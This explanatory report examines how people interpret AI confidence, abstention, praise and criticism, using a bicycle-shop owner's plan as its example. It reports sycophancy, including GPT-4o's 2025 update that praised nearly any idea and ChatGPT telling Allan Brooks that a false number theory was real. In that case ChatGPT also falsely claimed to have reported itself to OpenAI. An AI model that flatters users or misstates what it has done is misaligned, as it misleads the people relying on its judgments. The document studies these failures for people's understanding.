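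In a second experiment, 179 people read answers that began with phrases such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The answers came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers thought an answer more likely to be right when its wording was more confident or its explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, a task on which they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. So if the shop owner reads six paragraphs about her plan, their length may make her more confident in the verdict, even if the verdict admits some doubt.

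Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the responses in which it already did. With these responses, readers were better at judging the model's accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does not help someone who has no better source. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

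The researchers suggest two reasons why models sound surer than they should. People prefer detailed explanations, so training a model on their preferences may teach it to write overly convincing ones. And once a model has given an answer, it may generate whatever text best fits that answer.

### Different ways of expressing doubt

People who can look things up may benefit more from a warning. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For some of them, half of the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), while for others the doubt was impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

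People who saw the AI express doubt in the first person agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly than people who saw no doubt. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Doubt expressed impersonally had similar but weaker effects, which could be due to chance.

The researchers assigned the doubt at random, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong. Its benefit probably came from making people more careful. An AI that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions is no better than a coin toss, so almost any extra caution would help. With a more accurate AI, the same random doubt could make people reject correct answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) mentions research in which hedging made people accept an AI's answers less often without improving their accuracy.

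The phrase that introduces an answer can greatly affect how often people rely on it. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's". The figure for the plain phrase "I would answer it's" was also 68%, so people may treat an answer with no stated confidence as a fairly confident one. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

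*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research showing that people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean. Percentages avoid this problem, and earlier studies found that they can help people judge when to trust an AI. But they cannot help much when people and the AI struggle with the same cases. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, people sensibly accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but did not make better decisions, because they also did badly where the AI was unsure.

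More detailed information about uncertainty can even make people check less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing it. Marking the uncertainty of individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more, apparently without helping them detect errors. Showing uncertainty about the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, though they did not agree with the AI more. They may have treated the uncertainty information as a substitute for checking. If a chatbot marks one figure in the shop owner's forecast as doubtful, she may assume she can trust the rest.

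An AI's confidence may also affect how sure people are of themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. The difference was only 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and the cases where the AI was certain may also have been easier for people.

### Telling people how accurate an AI is

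A developer could tell users how often the AI is right overall instead of giving its confidence in each answer. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested this with 377 Americans. In each of 160 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then read an AI's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could change their estimate.

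Half of the participants learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, which was better than most humans, and that it correctly classified about 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. The other half learned nothing about its accuracy. At the end, the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI had been right (68.2% and 67.0%). The informed group had more faith in its "Over 21" recommendations, by 5.8 percentage points, but the two groups changed their estimates in much the same way during the task.

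The information may have had little effect because it is hard to turn an accuracy rate into a revised estimate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 45% chance that a person is over 21, or odds of 45 to 55. The AI gives an "Over 21" recommendation for 82.5% of people who are over 21 and 30% of those who are not, so the recommendation multiplies the odds by 2.75 (82.5 ÷ 30) and raises the probability to 69%. The table compares such calculations with what people did, averaged over both groups.

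| First estimate | AI's recommendation | People's final estimate | Calculated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | 53% | 69% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | 47% | 23% |
| About 97.6% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

By this standard, people changed their estimates too little when they were unsure and too much when they were nearly certain. But the calculation assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to whatever misleads people about a face. People who give extreme estimates may also be overconfident, in which case a large correction is sensible.

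People left their estimate unchanged in 78.6% of rounds, often because the AI agreed with them. The share of their estimates on the right side of 50% rose from 61.8% before the advice to 66.2% after it, while the AI's accuracy was 76.3%. Telling people how accurate the AI was did not stop them from underusing it. It might also fail to stop people from overusing a less accurate AI, but this experiment did not test that.

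People seem to learn more from seeing an AI's results than from reading about them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people thought its answers were correct, but its observed accuracy had more effect on whether they accepted them.

### Giving no answer

An AI can also decline to answer. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 questions about business plans. It can judge 60 of them with 90% accuracy, but it has to guess at the other 40 and gets half of those right. If it answers everything, it gives 74 right answers and 26 wrong ones, compared with 54 right and six wrong if it answers only the 60 it can judge. Its users lose 20 correct guesses, but they couldn't have told these from the 20 incorrect ones.

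Most AI systems nevertheless answer even when they are unlikely to be right, according to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested how withholding some advice affects people's response to the rest. They had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, each of which could be revised after seeing an AI's response. Some people received advice every time, while others saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The researchers had told the second group that the AI gave advice when it judged that its input would help.

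Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions. The table shows how often people switched to the recommended option on those decisions, grouped by how they had rated their own financial skill.

| Participants | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Considered themselves skilled (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

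There was a statistically significant difference in how withholding advice affected the more and less confident participants, though the drop among the less confident could be due to chance. Participants' beliefs about their own skill predicted how they responded to missing advice, but the accuracy of their first answers did not.

Among people who considered themselves skilled, those who always received advice seem to have grown tired of it. When their first answer was wrong, they accepted 57% of the advice early in the task but only 41% later. Among those whose AI sometimes gave no advice, acceptance did not fall (61% early, 67% later). This second group also found the task less mentally demanding, but the researchers estimated that this explained only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance. The group was not detectably more confident in the AI's recommendations, so there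 is little sign that withholding advice made the AI seem more expert.

The researchers withheld advice at random, and all the advice the AI gave was sound. The experiment therefore isolates people's reaction to missing advice. It leaves out the main practical benefit of withholding advice, which is that a well-designed system would withhold its worst answers.

The result suggests that a chatbot might more easily persuade an experienced shop owner to correct her prices if it had declined to judge her location. A beginner may be less happy to go without an answer. But all the participants were choosing among financial options, not hearing judgments of their own ideas.

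### Checking stated confidence against results

If a chatbot gives many business plans a 70% chance of success, about 70% of them should succeed. To test this, a researcher would define success, such as a shop covering its costs after three years, group the plans by the chance the chatbot had given them, and count the successes in each group. The table shows invented results for 100 plans.

| Stated chance of success | Plans | Successes expected | Actual successes | Actual success rate |
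|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 15 | 50% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 8 | 40% |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

This chatbot is overconfident, since it predicted 70 successes and only 50 occurred. If it gives the shop owner's plan a 90% chance, she should read this as 60%. Steyvers and colleagues summarised such results as the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here the gaps are 30, 20, 10 and 0 percentage points, and their weighted average is 20.

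To be useful, a chatbot must give higher chances to the plans that go on to succeed, as well as having a small average gap. If the chatbot in the table had given every plan a 50% chance, its average gap would have been zero, because half of the plans succeeded, but its verdicts would not have helped anyone choose between plans. On the measure used above for readers' estimates, it scores 0.61 (counting ties as half), which is only slightly better than guessing.

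The test requires many plans. If a chatbot accurately gives each of ten plans a 70% chance of success, five or fewer will still succeed about 15% of the time. With 30 plans, the chance of 15 or fewer successes is less than 2%. The shop owner has only one plan, so even its failure would not show that a 70% forecast was wrong. She has to depend on tests by developers or independent researchers.

### When results come late or never

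Results may take too long to be useful. Wolczynski and colleagues note that doctors often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out. Researchers testing verdicts on business plans could instead use plans from several years ago with known outcomes. They would have to remove identifying details and make sure the model had not learned the outcomes in training.

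Researchers could also use an early result in place of a later one. The shop owner could ask the chatbot how likely she is to get 50 bookings in a month at a trial stall, then run the stall. Researchers could check many such forecasts within weeks. But a good record on bookings supports the chatbot's long-term forecasts only if early bookings predict which shops survive.

The chatbot could forecast whether most of a panel of experienced editors would accept a poem, and the editors could then read it without knowing the forecast. A 70% chance would refer only to the editors' opinion, including any prejudices they share, so a poem they reject could still be good.

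The shop owner can test a chatbot's estimates without waiting to see how the business turns out. A shop cannot be more likely to survive for five years than for three, and its chances of success and failure must add up to 100%. She could also submit the same plan in two separate conversations, once as her own and once as a competitor's. If the estimated chance of success changes when nothing relevant to the business has, at least one estimate is wrong. A chatbot could pass all these tests and still be far too optimistic, but she can run them in a few minutes before she signs a lease.

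## Chatbot praise for weak ideas in 2025

A chatbot's praise can suddenly lose its value if the developer changes the model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat (2025), the chatbot began uncritically praising virtually any idea a user had. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

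Such indiscriminate praise deserves hardly any weight, but users had little reason to lower their opinion of ChatGPT that weekend. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. If the bicycle-shop owner had learned over several months how seriously to take ChatGPT's opinions, she would have been relying on her experience with a different model.

### How user ratings encouraged flattery

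OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model changed. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

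A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. This is a particular problem for verdicts on ideas, because people can rate an answer as soon as they read it, long before they know whether it was right. If a shop owner gives a thumbs-up to "your plan is excellent", the rating mostly records that she was pleased, and she is unlikely to change it if her shop closes three years later.

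OpenAI missed the problem in testing for a similar reason. The update did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The model's behaviour "felt" slightly off to some expert testers, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went with the users' opinion. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people also trusted an AI more when it approved of their conduct, so asking users which version they prefer is a poor way to detect flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the company's written guidelines, which have a section against sycophancy.

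### Allan Brooks and a new kind of number

ChatGPT continued to flatter users after OpenAI restored the old version. On May 6, about a week later, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who had not finished high school, watched a video about pi with his son and then asked ChatGPT some questions about it. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how Brooks came to believe over the next three weeks that he had made a historic discovery.

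When Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He then suggested that numbers might change over time. Within 36 messages of his first question about pi, ChatGPT told him that some of the most advanced thinkers were just beginning to whisper such things.

Brooks and ChatGPT soon named the idea "chronoarithmics", and ChatGPT wrote about it using headings, bullet points and mathematical symbols. It guided him through running code on the knapsack problem, a well-known puzzle about packing the most valuable load. The code ran on his laptop for hours, though he had no idea what it was doing. ChatGPT then claimed that the theory had broken modern encryption and urged him to warn the authorities. He wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and many cryptographers. One expert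 replied, sent him some puzzles to crack and then stopped answering.

Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether any of this was real, and according to Futurism, he asked for an honest opinion more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered, "Not even remotely crazy". When he objected that he had not finished high school, it mentioned Leonardo da Vinci's lack of formal education. On May 13 he asked whether it was stuck in a role-play, and it told him it was not.

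Brooks also consulted Gemini, Google's chatbot, which replied that if the theory worked, he would be an almost unprecedented genius. This didn't help, because anyone who broke modern encryption with a new kind of number would be a genius, and Brooks needed to know whether he had done it.

On May 24, after dozens of researchers had ignored him, Brooks started a new conversation with Gemini and asked more neutrally how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini put the odds that it was real at "approaching 0%". For half an hour he passed messages between the two chatbots. ChatGPT defended the theory at first but eventually said it was all fake. Either the new wording or the new conversation could explain why Gemini's answer was so different the second time.

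### Why Brooks believed it

Perceived expertise probably played a part. Brooks had used ChatGPT for years for emails, recipes and work, and had come to trust it. Users can often tell whether an answer to such tasks is good, but success with emails is weak evidence that a model can judge a new mathematical theory. The symbols and code may also have made ChatGPT seem competent to someone who could not read them. By the time his brother told him to snap out of it, Brooks trusted ChatGPT over him.

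Even people who know these systems well can find a chatbot's claims hard to dismiss. After admitting the deception, ChatGPT told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no ability to do. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether it was true.

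Other causes may explain as much. The conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on a part of it with more than 200 messages. According to Milton, they showed ChatGPT agreeing unwaveringly in 86% of its messages there and flattering Brooks as unique in 91%. Fifty favourable opinions from one chatbot, in a conversation already full of its own praise, are worth little more than one as evidence for a theory, whereas fifty from independent mathematicians would be strong evidence. The person reading the chatbot's opinions may not feel that difference.

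His circumstances mattered too. He had always felt capable of more. He was soon spending over ten hours a day on ChatGPT and sleeping badly. He told Michigan Public (2026) that he had no history of mental health problems. He also seems to have had nobody close to him who could judge the mathematics. He showed the exchanges to four old friends, who were enthusiastic. His brother objected to his state of mind, but not to any particular step in the theory.

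The end of the episode is just as hard to interpret. Gemini, a second chatbot, changed Brooks's mind after his brother had failed to, perhaps because Brooks gave machines' judgments more weight than people's. But Gemini also explained how ChatGPT could have produced convincing nonsense, and by then Brooks had begun to doubt the theory himself.

### What one case can prove

The transcript is good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote and in what order. It shows that a person can ask a chatbot for honesty dozens of times and still not get it. It doesn't show whether Brooks would have believed a human mathematician who wrote the same messages, or whether he would have lost interest if the praise had lasted only one evening. In the experiments on personal conflicts, approval influenced people about as much when it was labeled as human as when it was labeled as AI. But few people would praise a friend's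 theory for 300 hours, so a chatbot could do more harm than a person even if people gave each message the same weight.

Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, so his explanation of why he believed the chatbot is also one side's account in a legal dispute. In response to Adler's findings, OpenAI said that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a later test in which a newer ChatGPT model and Claude did better than Grok and Gemini with a simulated delusional user.

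Other people have had experiences like Brooks's. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, by their own or their families' account. Nine of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, for example about faster-than-light travel. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. Conversations tended to continue longer after such messages, though this may be because the most absorbed users prompted more of them.

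These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the messages, and it agreed with the researchers' majority judgment in only 78% of a sample. The researchers looked only for people who had suffered harm, so the study cannot show how often chatbots mislead users in general.

### Testing a theory that an AI has praised

In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a researcher writing as eggsyntax advises people in Brooks's position. The warning signs listed in the post include new terminology, a long conversation, no published research in the field, and a chatbot's assurance that the user is not crazy. Brooks's case matches all of these. The table summarises the recommended steps and the error each should reduce.

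| Step | Error it should reduce |
|---|---|
| Ask a leading model that has never discussed the idea, with memory switched off | The model picks up the user's hopes from earlier messages |
| Decide beforehand how much weight to give its answer | The user dismisses the answer because it is unwelcome |
| Present the idea as "the attached project", without saying whose it is | The model flatters the author |
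| Ask whether it is real research or the work of someone a chatbot has fooled | The question invites praise |
| Do not show the criticism to the first chatbot | The first chatbot talks the user out of it |
| Record a measurable prediction, then run an experiment that could refute it | The user finds support for the theory in any result |
| Send other people a short, modest summary | Nobody who can judge the idea reads it |

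Even in a new conversation, ChatGPT might not have given Brooks a fresh opinion, because in April 2025 OpenAI had given it access to details from users' earlier conversations. OpenAI has said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

Even a blind assessment should not settle whether a theory is sound. Suppose that one in ten such theories is sound, which is generous, and that a fresh model approves of 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. Out of 100 theories, it would approve of eight sound ones and 18 unsound ones. Its approval would therefore raise the chance that a theory is sound from 10% to only 31%, while its disapproval would lower it to about 3%. The post gives no figures for the accuracy of its recommended prompt, which might also make a model too harsh because it mentions people who have been fooled. A user could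 first test the prompt on a sound but little-known paper and on a theory known to be wrong.

One commenter objected that the advice describes science too narrowly, since scientists also make observations, explain existing results and leave experiments to others. The author largely agreed, but worried that people who had been fooled would assume any exception applied to them. The advice about experiments exempts pure mathematics, where researchers need a proof instead.

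### A checked proof and a promising idea

People now have better reason to think highly of an AI's mathematics than Brooks had in 2025. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that Anthropic's model Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andreas Maier, 2026) points out that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. But Alpöge released this proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

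Lean relies on a small trusted core, called the kernel, to check the reasoning, and other programs can check the same proof independently (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes the design). Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions that an AI-written Lean proof must answer before people believe it. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), describes how the proof met each of them:

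- **Is it a proof of the right statement?** Alpöge used a definition of the hypothesis that experts had already checked in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- **Does all of the code compile?** Dozens of people reported that it did.
- **Has anyone slipped in a changed definition or an extra assumption?** Two separate tools confirmed that the proved statement was the one in Mathlib.
- **Could Lean itself have a bug?** Several independently written kernels checked the proof, one of them in under 28 minutes.

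Within a day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib had certified the proof. Nobody had to decide how expert or trustworthy Claude was, and the proof's soundness doesn't depend on who signed it. People still have to trust the checking programs and the experts who read the statement being proved.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows the same difference. When the company announced the proof on a press call in September 2026, outsiders had only its word for it, according to The Next Web. OpenAI later published a Lean version that anyone could check. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the proof for some 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. A chatbot that calls a user's theory promising after a few seconds has done nothing comparable, even if its model is just as capable.

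A checked proof is also valid no matter how often the model failed on other problems. When OpenAI released solutions, with Lean code, to ten long-standing problems in summer 2026, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. That number would still matter to someone deciding how far to trust the model's unchecked opinion.

Buzzard's first question is the hardest to answer for a new theory, because no library contains an agreed statement of the theory. A chatbot could write a valid Lean proof of some trivial fact and call it the fundamental theorem of chronoarithmics. Brooks would then have needed someone who could read the statement and tell him it was trivial. His claim about encryption was easier to test, since a method that breaks codes should be able to decode a message. The cryptographer's puzzles were probably such a test.

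The bicycle-shop owner has no such test for her whole plan. A model's success in mathematics may be a good reason to trust the arithmetic in her sales forecast, but it is weak evidence that the forecast assumes the right number of customers.

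## Setting a model's praise and criticism

No program can check the bicycle-shop owner's plan as Lean checks a proof, so the value of a model's praise to her depends on how often the model also praises plans that fail. A verdict's diagnostic value is how much it should change someone's mind, given how often the judge gives it to good work and to weak work.

### What praise and criticism are worth

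Suppose that people show a model 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good, and that it praises 90% of the good ideas and 60% of the weak ones. It then praises 90 good ideas and 540 weak ones, so its praise raises the chance that an idea is good from 10% to about 14%. A user who thinks the model praises only 10% of weak ideas would expect it to praise 90 good ideas and 90 weak ones, and would put the chance at 50%.

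That user is right about how the model treats good ideas but wrong about how it treats weak ones. This mistake is easy to make because people mostly see a model's judgments of their own ideas, and they seldom know which of those ideas are weak.

A developer who wants praise to mean more should therefore start by making the model praise fewer weak ideas. If the model praised every good idea, a praised idea would still have only about a 16% chance of being good. If it instead halved the share of weak ideas it praises, to 30%, that chance would be 25%.

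This model's criticism is more informative than its praise. It criticises 10 good ideas and 360 weak ones, so its criticism lowers the chance that an idea is good from 10% to about 3%. People who know that a chatbot flatters should take its rare criticism seriously. The table compares this model with a harsh one, which criticises 90% of weak ideas but also 60% of good ones.

| Model | Chance the idea is good after praise | Chance after criticism |
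|---|---|---|
| Lenient (praises 90% of good ideas, 60% of weak ones) | 14% | 3% |
| Harsh (praises 40% of good ideas, 10% of weak ones) | 31% | 7% |

Users who give the harsh model's criticism too much weight can end up abandoning good ideas. Suppose a good idea returns 20 times the money spent trying it and a weak one returns nothing, so an idea is worth trying if it has more than a 5% chance of being good. After the harsh model criticises an idea, that chance is still 7%, so the user should go ahead. But a user who believes the model is an expert that criticises only 10% of good ideas would estimate the chance at about 1% and give up. If everyone reasoned this way, 60 of the 100 good ideas would go untried.

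Such losses are hard to detect because nobody learns whether a shop that never opened would have succeeded, whereas a shop that fails is evidence against the praise it received. A developer trying to reduce flattery could therefore make a model too harsh and see few complaints.

### When a model echoes its user

A model's verdict can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly if it depends on what the user already believes rather than on the idea itself. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this mathematically. In the paper's setup, a user forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence and tells a chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and replies with examples drawn from the world as it is, so the user's beliefs move towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot replies with examples that would be expected if the hypothesis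 were true. If the user takes these for independent evidence, each one makes the hypothesis look more likely.

For example, suppose 80% of bicycle repair shops prosper in towns with strong demand and 40% in towns with weak demand. The shop owner thinks there is a 60% chance that demand in her town is strong, and asks the chatbot about five shops in similar towns. Demand is actually weak, so a fair sample would contain about two shops that prospered and three that failed. After hearing about those, she should lower her estimate to 18%. But if the chatbot matches her hopes by picking four shops that prospered and one that failed, the same reasoning will raise her estimate to 89%.

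Batista and Griffiths also proved that such a chatbot leaves people's beliefs unchanged on average. Suppose 100 owners share her 60% estimate, and 60 of them tell the chatbot that demand is strong while 40 say it is weak. The chatbot then tells each owner about one shop. On average, 64 hear of a success and raise their estimate to 75%, while 36 hear of a failure and lower it to 33%. The average estimate is still 60%. As the conversations continue, owners on both sides become surer of what they told the chatbot, but as a group they know no more than before.

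The researchers tested this by giving 557 people a puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they told an AI based on GPT-5.1 what they thought the rule was and how sure they were. Between rounds, the AI gave them another sequence that fitted the true rule. The table shows how many had found the rule by the end.

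| How the AI behaved | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers, whatever the participant's guess | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Enthusiastically agreed, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Followed its normal behaviour | 5.9% |

GPT-5.1's normal behaviour did about as badly as deliberately confirming people's guesses, and it inflated their confidence by a similar amount. Number sequences chosen to disprove a guess helped less than random ones, perhaps because they changed too little. For example, someone who guesses "increasing by two" and then sees 2, 8, 14 can still believe that the numbers have to increase.

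The puzzle suits the theory unusually well because most first guesses are special cases of the true rule, so people learn nothing from an example that fits their guess. More people also dropped out when the sequences were random, with 16.1% giving no final confidence rating. But counting all of them as failures would still leave the discovery rate at about 25%, far above the rate for the AI's normal behaviour.

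### Different kinds of sycophancy

In the puzzle, a chatbot could mislead people without praising them or writing anything false. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by defining sycophancy as excessive or uncritical alignment with what a user asserts, whether about facts, judgments or feelings. Under this definition, an accurate reply can be sycophantic if its purpose is to please the user.

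A single score is therefore a poor measure of sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, three sets of instructions and compared these personas with the model's default behaviour. The objective persona had to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. The mildly sycophantic one had to be supportive and voice disagreement very gently, and the strongly sycophantic one had to agree even if that made its answers less accurate. The table shows how they did on published tests.

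| Behaviour | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Accepted the user's assumptions | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Took the side of whoever described a conflict, from both sides | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Gave the right answer after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |

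The two sycophantic personas validated users equally often, but the stronger one abandoned far more correct answers. All four personas scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test in which no user expressed an opinion, so the instructions had changed how the model responded to people but had hardly affected its general knowledge.

One of the tests was close to the question of how a model judges people's own work. The model gave feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, with and without a remark from the user. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which feedback was more positive. If the remark had no effect, feedback given with it would be more positive in about 50% of cases, excluding ties.

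| The user's remark | Objective | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Really likes the work | 65.2% | 94.7% |
| Wrote the work | 64.4% | 79.5% |
| Did not write the work | 48.0% | 45.6% |
| Really dislikes the work | 7.1% | 2.2% |

The default model gave more favorable feedback on work the user claimed to have written, and its opinion followed the user's stated likes and dislikes even more closely. The last row matters for criticism because a discouraged owner who tells a chatbot that she dislikes her plan will probably get a harsher verdict than it deserves, and may take that verdict as independent confirmation that she should stop. Instructing the model to be objective roughly halved the advantage of claiming authorship, but did much less to reduce its agreement with users who disliked the work.

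### Accuracy and user approval

Naveed and Fain then tested how people responded to the four personas. In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated their satisfaction with the objective persona at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default model, and trusted it less (3.73 compared with 4.26). They also found it less respectful than any of the others, although it had been instructed to be respectful. The sycophantic personas scored no higher than the default on any of these ratings.

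The persona had no detectable effect on how often people changed their opinions. People became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the default model, though correcting for the number of outcomes tested made this result less certain. Perhaps a good critic should make people less confident, but these questions had no right answers that could show whether the drop was justified.

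In the other study, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They got feedback at least twice from one persona, then revised the emails themselves. People advised by the objective persona added about 15 words, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one. A language model graded the emails from 0 to 5. Scores rose by about 0.3 points on average, with no detectable difference between personas.

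Candid feedback may still be useful. After adjustment for the first drafts, the objective persona's advantage over the default could plausibly have been as large as 0.18 points, more than half of the average improvement. A short complaint also leaves little room for a critic to help, so a business plan with a false assumption would be a better test.

The figures of 81.9% and 59.6% came from a benchmark, while the ratings came from conversations about other things, so nobody in these studies knowingly preferred a less accurate assistant. The researchers also did not vary tone and agreement separately, so people may have disliked being contradicted, or only the way the objective persona contradicted them. Either way, a developer who relies on ratings would choose the default model over the more accurate one. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in 2025 carried the same risk.

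### Slanted advice that still helped

Sycophantic advice can still be better than none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared it with no advice, which Cheng and colleagues did not do. In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. They first indicated which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chatted with an AI for about three minutes, and for others they decided alone.

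The researchers designed the standard chatbot to resemble products like ChatGPT, and it was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Of the 249 researchers asked for a prediction, 82% expected it to push people with opposite leanings further apart.

Without AI, the choices of people with opposite leanings differed by about one standard deviation. The chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. A second version, instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning, raised supporting considerations 77% of the time and left the gap about the same as with no AI.

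Moving closer together does not necessarily mean deciding better, but on decisions with a correct answer, the standard chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. On the other decisions, people became more confident that they had chosen well, but there is no way to tell whether they had.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped by supplying information. The gap narrowed more in conversations where it stated more facts and raised a larger share of opposing considerations, although the researchers did not assign these at random. They also suggest that people who are used to chatbots expect some slant and allow for it, which fits with the gap narrowing more among people who used AI at least weekly.

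The result is compatible with the puzzle experiment, where the AI could help only through the sequences it chose. In this study, about four in ten of the considerations the AI raised went against the person's leaning, and it could also explain how to calculate a tax bill. A slanted adviser can be useful if it tells people things they did not know. The shop owner may benefit from a flattering reply that mentions insurance costs, but a reply that says only "excellent plan" gives her no new information.

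Her situation also differs from that of the participants, who had formed their leanings only minutes earlier and had made nothing of their own. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is involved, and hers could well be involved in a plan she has worked on for a year.

People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the standard one. Together with Naveed and Fain's ratings, this suggests that users like roughly the amount of agreement they already get, and that developers would gain little approval by adding flattery and might lose some by cutting it. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and every one raised more supporting than opposing considerations on average, with no clear trend since 2024.

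The balance of supportive and opposing arguments also predicted people's choices better than flattering language did, so a developer might keep a model's friendly tone and change which arguments it includes. There was no sign that supportive arguments made people more receptive to opposing ones. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found that people accepted an AI's disagreement more often when it came with a compliment. Both findings are correlations, so they don't establish whether praise helps people accept criticism.

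### What developers ask of their models

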